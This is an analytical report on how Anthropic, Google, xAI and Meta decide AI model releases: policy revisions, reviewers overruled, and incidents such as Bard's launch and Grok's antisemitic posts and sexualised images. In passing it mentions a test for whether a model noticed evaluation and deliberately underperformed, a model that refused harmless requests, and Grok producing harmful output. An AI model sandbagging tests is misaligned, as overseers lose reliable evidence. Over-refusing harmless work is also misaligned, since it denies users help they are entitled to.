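Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Even a longer laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards needed at later levels might also be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called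 protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's central argument was that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It therefore now promises to carry out only some of its old commitments whatever rivals do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections. It has turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

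Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the change for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, though the views are their own. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they write that they reacted badly at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have sent governments a strong signal, and that a report admitting risks are too high will not have the same effect if the company carries on anyway.

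Williams and Freund became more positive on a closer reading. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and its old promise was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0 widened this exception, saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also noted the argument of Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have such serious consequences.

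That last argument is good, and it applies to any lab with strict thresholds. The people who judge whether a model has crossed a line will feel the consequences of saying yes. A lab can make those consequences less severe, but it can also give the judgement to someone who doesn't bear them, which version 3.0 did not do. Williams and Freund suggested a modest step in this direction, requiring the board's approval to release any model above a certain level of ability.

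Anthropic still promises to delay in certain cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will hold that model back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its serious competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met. In April it also made explicit in the policy that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, which leaves that decision to the people who run the company.

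Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with published goals that it does not treat as binding. It has met at least one of them, which was to develop by January 2027 an internal method for breaking its own biological and chemical safeguards that did as well as all the outside testers it pays to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that staff finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. However, Anthropic assessed its own work, and a research target is easier to meet voluntarily than a rule that could stop a product.

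### Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, mainly to find and fix flaws in important software. It restricted access because the model's ability to find flaws could also help attackers.

No threshold in the policy required this. Version 2.2 had listed hacking as an ability to watch and mentioned limited access or a phased release as possible responses, but Version 3.0 removed the references to hacking. Anthropic's leaders were more cautious than their own rules. OpenAI later acted similarly when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for faults that its thresholds did not cover. Anthropic's decision supports the view that people matter more than written policy at the company. It also shows that a company can drop a commitment without becoming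 reckless.

The case is a less clear test of the gate. There is no public evidence that Anthropic planned a general release and then narrowed it, so the restriction may have been the plan from the start. A shortage of computing power could also make a lab limit access to an expensive model. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, and there is no good public estimate of what they would have been worth. In return, according to its 2026 Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), cyber-defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, although Anthropic did not say how many of them Mythos Preview had found.

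In November, by contrast, Anthropic concluded that no further restriction was necessary. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

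Nothing suggests the judgement delayed or narrowed the release. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November and began presenting its share sale to investors the next day, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. Bad news about biological weapons would have been awkward that week. There is no sign that the timing influenced the judgement, but the two people who sign such judgements had an obvious interest in the result.

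The rewritten policy had also reduced what Anthropic would have to do if a model reached the higher biological threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected that such a model would need new, stricter safeguards, ASL-4, before release. Under version 3.4, it would have to extend protections of the existing strength to more kinds of use, and share what it knew about the most worrying threats with policymakers. An honest finding that the model had reached the threshold would therefore have been much less burdensome in November 2026 than a year earlier, as Karnofsky intended, but it would also have done much less to hold back its release.

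### Rewriting a gate instead of overriding it

An override leaves a trace inside a company, because the person who objected and the person who went ahead both remember it. Someone who can rewrite a safety check doesn't need to override it, because once the rule has changed, reviewers can approve the same model in good conscience and there is no override to record.

At Anthropic, Amodei and the officer decide on releases and also propose changes to the policy that governs those decisions. The board must approve policy changes but not releases, which provides some protection. It consults the Trust before approving a change, but the Trust cannot veto it. The policy is voluntary because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate framework.

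Some revisions have followed Anthropic's own lapses. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had designed some tests without the safety margin its policy required. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the short interval had made staff rush, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the margin reliably. Both explanations are believable, and three days hardly matter, but NASA's managers also had a believable engineering reason each time they accepted a little more damage to the O-rings.

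The threshold for automated research is a more serious example, because Anthropic changed it in February, April and July 2026. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were slowing down. It argues that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which level progress would not indicate. The threshold also affects outside scrutiny, because unless the Trust asks for an external review, Anthropic must commission one only when a model has crossed the threshold and the public Risk Report leaves out important information.

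Anthropic has a fair reply to the general objection to rewriting its policy. It has always called the policy a living document, and a company that never corrected a bad rule would be less safe. It also publishes every version with a list of changes and usually a marked-up comparison, so outsiders can see a rewritten rule much more easily than a private override. The objection is much stronger when a particular model is waiting for release. The clearest case is the May 2025 footnote, which loosened a security requirement days before Anthropic first had to meet it. The February 2026 change was far larger, but no specific release is known to have depended on it.

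Anthropic could revise its rules as it learns without letting a launch influence them. For example, it could apply any looser rule only to models it has not yet trained, or require the Trust to approve each one. It does neither, and California's SB 53 doesn't require it to.

### METR's staff inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR can publish what it finds, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

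As far as is publicly known, METR's staff cannot stop a release. The comparison with bank examiners therefore overstates their authority, since an examiner works for a supervisor with legal powers, while METR has only publicity and whatever influence it gains by raising a concern early.

Early access is still much better than the policy's ordinary external review. Those reviewers receive a Risk Report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the company may have released the model. Staff inside the company can raise a problem while people are still deciding, and can compare a finished report with the arguments that preceded it. Mowshowitz noted that by late October METR had already questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk reports.

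Mowshowitz also observed that embedded evaluators were the only part of a proposed slowdown that Anthropic would accept unilaterally, and that it wanted the rest to apply across the industry. That is consistent with the reasoning behind version 3.0, because letting observers in barely weakens a company's position against its rivals, while waiting could weaken it a great deal.

The six may also be able to learn some things that aren't in Anthropic's documents, such as whether the Responsible Scaling Officer has ever refused to sign and, if so, what happened next, and whether anyone proposed the May 2025 footnote because Opus 4 would otherwise have failed.

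## Google: product divisions, review councils and DeepMind

Like Anthropic, Google had an unreleased chatbot in 2022. Google had announced its chatbot, LaMDA, the year before, and had more to lose than Anthropic by releasing one. Search advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, more than half the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google fits the divisional type better than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Units such as Search, Cloud and Android own products and set launch dates, while many of the people who build and review AI models work elsewhere in the company.

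### Researchers, reviewers and product owners before 2023

Two research groups built Google's large models. Google Brain was part of Google's research division, while DeepMind, a London company Google bought in 2014, operated largely separately. Neither owned a major consumer product, so a researcher who wanted the public to use a chatbot had to persuade a product division to adopt it.

The idea also had to satisfy central reviewers. Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. Six months later it described three groups that applied them: a responsible innovation team that made the first assessment, senior experts from across Alphabet, and a council of senior executives. According to Google, the reviewers relied on precedents to decide whether the company should pursue an application. The executives' council made decisions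 that might affect several products.

On paper, these reviewers could refuse a project themselves, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes the pre-launch review as one a team "can request", so at least some reviews may have depended on the product team asking for them.

Google handled outside scrutiny and internal dissent less well. In 2019 it announced an external council on AI ethics and dissolved it ten days later, as Android Authority's *That week-old Google AI ethics council?* (2019) recounts. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team studying the ethics of AI, left after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), which referred to her only as "a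 prominent researcher", reported that the company had since made its reviews of research papers more consistent and transparent. Other employees could still have concluded from her departure that objecting was risky.

By 2022 the responsible innovation team belonged to a company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). That put the team outside the product divisions, where it should be according to a theory of divisional firms, but senior executives could still take over decisions from the team.

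### Why Google kept LaMDA inside

LaMDA grew out of an earlier chatbot, Meena, built mainly by the researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that the two had pressed Google to demonstrate the chatbot publicly and add it to Google Assistant. Executives refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a rival, Character.AI. Google did not let outsiders try LaMDA until August 2022, when it opened a few tightly restricted demonstrations to small groups of users.

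The safety concerns had some basis. Google's paper on LaMDA, published in January 2022, found that the model remained below human levels in safety and in supporting its statements with sources. Google was also cautious because of its reputation, since people expect a search company to be right and LaMDA made things up. At a staff meeting two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the company ran a greater reputational risk than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported.

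Many commentators also suspected a commercial motive. A chatbot gives one answer instead of a page of links and advertisements, and each answer cost more to produce than a page of search results. This explanation fits the timing, but there is no public evidence that an executive held LaMDA back to protect advertising. Anthropic, which had no search business to protect, also withheld a chatbot in 2022, so a company could be wary of chatbots without that motive.

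Reputation was probably the main reason Google held LaMDA back. In March 2023 it released a chatbot based on LaMDA that still had many of LaMDA's faults, which Google would have had to fix first if its safety standards had been decisive. By then, ChatGPT had changed what the public would tolerate from a chatbot and made it embarrassing for Google not to have one.

LaMDA is a weak example of a safety check delaying a release. Executives cited safety when they turned down a proposal from researchers, but Google had no known plan to launch LaMDA. Under Google's structure, a release needed both a willing product division and reviewers' approval, so LaMDA would stay unreleased unless somebody powerful pushed for it.

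### Bard and the faster reviews

In December 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, reassigned teams to work on AI products, according to the New York Times. The newspaper reported in January 2023 that Google planned to show more than 20 AI products that year and to raise the level of risk it would accept. Google would also use a fast-track process called the Green Lane to press reviewers to approve products sooner. In public, Google described its "more formalized" governance of AI as key to its innovation strategy in *Responsible AI*, a post looking back at 2022.

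Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement showed it making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. According to Bloomberg, Bard gave one employee who tried it instructions for landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and gave another advice on scuba diving that could have caused serious injury or death. One employee's plea not to launch it reached nearly 7,000 colleagues.

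The New York Times reported in April that two reviewers had concluded the month before that Bard made false and dangerous statements, and had recommended that Google not release it. Two people told the newspaper that Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation team, had removed this recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources likewise said that Gennai had overruled her team.

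Gennai disputed this. She told the New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, since she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

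These accounts differ on what happened to the document, but in each of them the reviewers did not decide whether to launch Bard. They lost that decision because Bard was called an "experiment". Sending the question to senior leaders was consistent with Google's written process, because Bard could affect Search and other products. But under that process reviewers were supposed to assess the launch, so telling them to give no opinion on it was a departure. If the New York Times's sources are right, the leaders may also have approved Bard without knowing that the people who had examined it wanted to stop it, much as NASA's top managers approved Challenger's launch without hearing of Thiokol's objections.

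Google opened Bard on 21 March to adults in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. It told the New York Times that it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debate. The reviewers may have narrowed the release, but there is no known plan for a wider one to compare it with.

Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, had a clearer effect on Bard's release. Google had intended to launch the chatbot in the European Union in June, but waited until July after the commission said it had not received the privacy information it needed. The commission could ask for documents and expect the company to wait, without having to persuade anyone inside Google that Bard was dangerous.

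### Who owns a release after the merger

In April 2023, a month after Bard opened, Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. He wanted faster progress, and the merger ended the two labs' rivalry for computing power and staff. A year later he moved Google's responsible AI researchers into the new unit, and in October 2024 he added the team that runs the Gemini app, formerly Bard.

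Google DeepMind used to be more separate from the product business, but it now builds the models, reviews their release and runs one of the main products that use them. Its safety researchers can now more easily reach the people preparing a launch, but both work for the same unit head. Boeing's approvers were in a similar position when they checked the 737 MAX, because they worked inside the commercial division.

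Other divisions still decide what to do with a finished model. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) explains that the company has long assessed risks separately for a model and for each product that uses it, because the same model may be harmless in one setting and not in another. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes "executive reviewers" who weigh test results and safeguards before making a launch decision, but does not identify them. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, gives the fullest account of the current bodies. The table combines it with version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

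| Body | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approve the release of a model |
| Central risk reviewers and launch forums for applications | Review products that use a model |
| An "appropriate governance function" | Accept the residual risk, without which a model that has reached a threshold may not go to outside users |
| AGI Futures Council (senior managers and members of Alphabet's board) | Advise on the long-term risks and opportunities of very advanced AI |
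| AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, and Trust & Compliance Council | Approve plans for dealing with a model near a threshold, according to the 2025 framework, which listed them as examples |

The 2026 framework no longer names any of the three councils in the last row. Google mentions the Responsibility and Safety Council in connection with its robots, so at least one still exists. But outsiders can't tell whether any of the three can still delay the release of a Gemini model.

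### Who accepts the residual risk

Google's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover help with weapons and hacking, large-scale manipulation, and the acceleration of AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. If a model reaches a level in either tier, staff build safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. For the higher tier, they must also write a safety case. Google can release the model only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For abilities linked to AI research and loss of control, high-risk uses inside the company need the same approval.

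The default is therefore no release, as a strict gate requires. But Google doesn't identify who gives the approval. It is probably the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, but neither document confirms this. Google lists a description of its governance structure among the additions in version 3.1. Its three sentences mention clearly defined responsibilities, escalation procedures, and legal, compliance and safety reviews, but no person, committee or job title. OpenAI's rules give the final decision to the chief executive or his delegate, and Anthropic's require two signatures. Google's rules would fail the first part of the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, because nobody outside the company can name the owner of the decision.

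The framework also lets the approver conclude that a release adds little risk because other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have comparable provisions, but theirs require a public announcement or extra approvals. At Google the comparison is one factor in an ordinary review, and an approver could give it little weight or rely on it heavily without having to tell anybody.

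Google checks updates less thoroughly than new models. It makes a full assessment before a new model's first external release, then repeats it for later versions only if they are substantially more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. This spares reviewers unnecessary work, but a harmful routine update could be released without central review, which seems the most likely failure in a lab organised into product divisions. This is especially likely if the harm comes from changed behaviour rather than greater ability.

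### The image generator of February 2024

On 22 February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped its chatbot from generating pictures of people. Users who asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 had received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Search, explained that engineers had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where showing a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

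The withdrawal came after the release, so it isn't an example of a safety check delaying a release. Pichai told staff that the errors were unacceptable and promised structural changes and better launch processes. The most likely cause was a missing test, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update a year later. Google's staff had worried about one kind of biased image and apparently did not test thoroughly for the opposite kind.

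The feature's return is more informative. A few days after the withdrawal, Hassabis said he hoped to have it back within weeks, but Google did not restore it until late August, and at first only for paying customers. The feature therefore came back later than planned, and the delay followed a specific finding. Google was also finishing a better image model, Imagen 3, which powered the restored feature, so performance may explain much of the wait. Still, Google kept a popular feature off the market for six months after a public embarrassment, whereas its reviewers had struggled to delay Bard by a few weeks.

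### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within a week offered it to all users of the free Gemini app. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised governments that it would be open about how it assessed such models. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published the safety report and would not say whether it had given the model to British or American government testers.

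Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a short report in mid-April. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan quoted an AI governance expert who called Google's report "meager" and "worrisome".

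In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter and set out the case in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The signatories argued that calling a model experimental did not excuse Google when anyone could use it. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But it told Time magazine that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. The institute's tests therefore came too late to inform the decision to launch, though they could still lead to a fix or a withdrawal.

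The late report doesn't prove that Google tested the model late, since the company may have had a complete internal assessment on 25 March and been slow to publish it. The published results showed that the model had not reached a Critical Capability Level, though its hacking ability had triggered an early warning. Version 2.0 of the framework called for a response to such a warning, under a plan approved by bodies such as the three councils. Google said it was putting a plan in place but did not say who had approved it or when.

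The word "experimental" may also have mattered inside Google. Version 2.0 required a governance body to approve the safety case for a model that had reached a critical level before "general availability", but did not make clear whether an experimental release to millions of people needed the same approval. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached such a level, so the gap made no known difference. Version 3.1 has since closed most of the gap. It requires approval before any external deployment of a model that has reached a threshold, and it allows Google to skip the full capability assessment only in low-risk cases, such as release to a small group of trusted testers.

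Google also changed its practice, publishing the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) when that model launched in November and giving the AI Security Institute early access. The criticism probably helped, but Google also had legal reasons to be prompt, because by then the EU's rules on general-purpose models had taken effect and California had passed SB 53.

### What Google disclosed about Gemini 4 Argon

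Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, two days after OpenAI confirmed that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber-defence that would be "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that organisations that defend computer systems got it first. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were next, with no date for everyone else. Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October.

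A two-week head start for defenders is a sensible precaution with a model that can find security flaws. But Google announced the stages at the outset, so they seem to have been planned rather than forced by a safety finding. Nothing public suggests that a reviewer delayed the model or tried to.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which came with the general release, devotes over 60 pages to dangerous abilities, safeguards, jailbreaks and loss of control, and includes outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. It concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating it from end to end. It also considers whether the model noticed that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

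The report's chapters on safeguards, misuse and loss of control cover the model and the tests. None of their headings concerns who accepted the residual risk, what the reviewers recommended, or whether anyone disagreed. A reader can check much of Google's reasoning about Argon but cannot find out whether the testers could have stopped the release. For a company with this many review bodies, that is the more important gap, because each body may assume that another holds the veto.

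### Does a market leader wait and a challenger hurry?

Google's history suggests that product divisions slow releases while their company leads the market and speed them up once it falls behind. Suppose a chatbot would earn 10 units of profit but cost the search business 15, and its faults carry an expected cost of 5. Releasing it would lose the company 10, so it waits. Once a rival has released a chatbot, search will lose the 15 whatever the company does. Releasing its own would now gain the company 5, so it goes ahead. The faults are as dangerous as before and the reviewers' advice has the same weight in both decisions, even though it appears to have settled the first and been ignored in the second.

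Good evidence supports the half of the rule about challengers. Google sped up its reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's success, Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot despite OpenAI's warning when it was far behind in search, and Boeing rushed the 737 MAX after Airbus moved first. In each case, a division or its parent company had customers to win back and a deadline to meet.

The main evidence for the rule's claim about leaders is LaMDA, and concern for reputation explains that case at least as well as divisional interests do. The claim also fits later events poorly. Gemini 3 put Google at or near the front in late 2025, and Google added the model to Search the day it launched. Supporters of the rule could reasonably answer that ChatGPT still had more users than Gemini, so Google remained a challenger in the market that mattered. But if "leading" can mean having either the best model or the most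 customers, the rule will fit almost any outcome.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from having divisions. A company with a single profitable product would face the same trade-off, because a new product could compete with the existing one. But a division has its own revenue to defend and the standing to refuse a new product, which probably made it harder for LaMDA's developers to find a sponsor. The change in 2022, however, came from above the divisions. Pichai reassigned the teams, shortened the reviews and merged the laboratories, while the divisions and the central reviewers stayed largely in place. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of its votes, joined some of the strategy meetings, but no public evidence shows that they decided a release.

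Google's reviewers seem to have had the most influence when their advice agreed with what the business already wanted. Google has not published an example of reviewers stopping a launch that a division wanted and that competition made urgent. It would need such an example to show that its reviewers have power of their own.

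## xAI and Meta: release decisions under a controlling founder

Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. Both also run their companies, unlike Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold a majority of Alphabet's votes but leave others to run it. An employee who objects to a release at SpaceX or Meta can argue or resign, but nobody can remove the person who overrules them. Altman lacked that protection at OpenAI and returned after his dismissal because staff and Microsoft backed him.

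### Votes that outlast an objection

Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in March 2023. He merged it with his social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined business on 2 February 2026. The lab now calls itself SpaceXAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), though its latest safety framework still uses the old name.

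SpaceX went public in June 2026. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect just over half of the board. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns most of those shares. He held 48.4 per cent of the company at the end of June and has had more than 82 per cent of the votes since the listing, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). A group of investors noted in a letter, reported by Fortune (2026), that he cannot be fired without his own votes.

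Suing is also hard because SpaceX's bylaws let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they together hold 3 per cent of its shares, a stake worth roughly $55 billion at August's share price. Musk's companies may soon become even more closely tied. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the boards of both companies formed committees in October to explore a merger.

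Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is part of the company rather than a separate firm. Zuckerberg holds about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but 61 per cent of its votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The proposal asked Meta to publish the votes of each share class separately, which would show when he had outvoted the other shareholders. Barchart (2026) reported that in May 2026 shareholders rejected several proposals from outside investors.

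Musk is slightly harder to remove than Zuckerberg. Molla notes in *SpaceX filings reportedly show no one can fire Elon Musk except Elon* that a board can usually dismiss the chief executive even when a founder holds extra votes. SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk, whereas Meta's could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, though he could then replace them.

Any chief executive can overrule a safety team, with or without a majority of shareholder votes. Voting control matters more afterwards, if the release goes badly. At most companies the board might then replace the chief executive, which gives the chief executive a reason to listen to the safety team beforehand. Musk and Zuckerberg can lose money and reputation over a bad release, but their voting control means they can't lose their jobs.

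### xAI's rules

Under the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. The framework covers weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. If the risks are too high, xAI may limit some features to trusted users, add controls or repeat the assessment.

The default is therefore no release, as at Google. But the framework doesn't identify who makes the judgement. It assigns "risk owners" to reduce the risks xAI has identified and watch for incidents, without giving them the power to stop a release. Its governance section is two sentences long. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies, including xAI and Meta, sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

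xAI (2025) had set two numerical limits in the previous version, dated 30 December. A model could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to lie in fewer than half of the tests on a benchmark that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. The second limit was remarkably generous, but at least an outsider could check it. The 2026 version has no such numbers. It also leaves out a passage allowing that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark, so its wording is stricter but harder to test.

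The December version also counted Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because xAI could watch the public use it and respond quickly to problems. This monitoring may well find faults that laboratory tests miss, but only after the public has encountered them.

### Grok's antisemitic posts and the launch of Grok 4

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was parroting the established news media and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Late on 7 July an update changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The new instructions included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and reflecting the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames.

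xAI later said that the faulty update had been active for 16 hours. On 8 July it deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Public outrage was apparently enough, since no regulator had yet had time to act. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. On 12 July xAI apologised for the chatbot's "horrific behavior" and blamed outdated code, which it said was separate from the underlying language model.

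xAI had already promised to prevent this sort of mistake. In May, Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and said employees would no longer be able to make such changes without review. It has not said publicly who reviewed the July update, or whether anybody did.

On the night of 9 July, about a day after xAI silenced the old version, Musk launched Grok 4 in a live broadcast. Launching a new model was defensible if the fault lay only in the instructions, but xAI did not publish that diagnosis until three days after the launch. Users soon found related problems in Grok 4. It sometimes searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, and when asked for its surname, it sometimes answered "Hitler" after finding jokes about the earlier episode online. xAI said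 on 15 July that it had changed the model's instructions to fix both problems. If xAI had delayed the launch by a few days to test for a repeat of the week's scandal, it would probably have caught at least one of them.

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, Fortune (2025) reported. The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. In February xAI (2025) had published a draft framework, promising an update within three months, but the draft applied only to models not yet in development. Grok 4's training had begun in about September 2024, according to a data disclosure that xAI published later, so the draft didn't cover it. xAI (2025) dated its next version 20 August, six weeks after the launch. xAI had therefore broken no release rule in its own framework, because none applied to its most capable model.

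The best evidence of an internal objection is a lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX, filed in June 2026 by Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025. Kim says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, including that Grok might incite discrimination or spread information about weapons of mass destruction. TechCrunch reported the suit, and ifeng relayed the report in *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). Neither company had commented when the story appeared. These are one side's allegations, but they are specific, and the case could produce documents showing who heard the warnings.

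### Sexualised images of real people

In August 2025 xAI gave its image and video generator a "Spicy" mode. A reporter for The Verge quickly found that it would produce topless videos of Taylor Swift even when the user hadn't asked for nudity. In late December, X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Many asked it to undress women, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed minors. One group of researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post.

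CNN reported on 8 January 2026 that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok. One source said he had complained at a recent meeting about restrictions on the image generator. Three members of xAI's small safety team, including its head of product safety, had announced in the weeks before that they were leaving. The Washington Post reported in February that the team had two or three people for most of 2025, and that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images.

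These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and none of them shows Musk rejecting a formal recommendation to hold back the editing button, but they fit his public statements. In a social media post in March, he wrote that anything allowed in an R-rated film was allowed in Grok's image generator, PC Gamer reported. The founder was setting a release standard on a subject that xAI's framework doesn't cover.

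xAI answered journalists' questions in early January with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. This may be true, but it was a narrow reply, because most of the complaints concerned adults, or people in underwear and bikinis.

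On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, a change the British government called insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and American lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, X said it had stopped all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following days still obtained sexualised images from 45 of 55 requests, and from 29 of 43 in a second round in late January.

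xAI thus took less than a day to restrict the antisemitic replies without an order from any government, but two to three weeks to restrict the images, under pressure from several. Part of the difference may be technical, since replacing faulty instructions is easier than recognising every way of asking for a sexualised picture. But X could have switched off the editing button at any time, and it managed to put image generation behind a subscription overnight. The likelier reason is that the posts embarrassed Musk, while the image generator was a product he wanted with fewer restrictions.

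The financial penalty has probably been too small to change Musk's mind. SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). Musk's share of $500 million would be about $240 million, or 0.03 per cent of the value of his stake in August. SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that Grok's looser modes could generate non-consensual imagery and that the company had already lost access to some markets, but it kept offering those modes.

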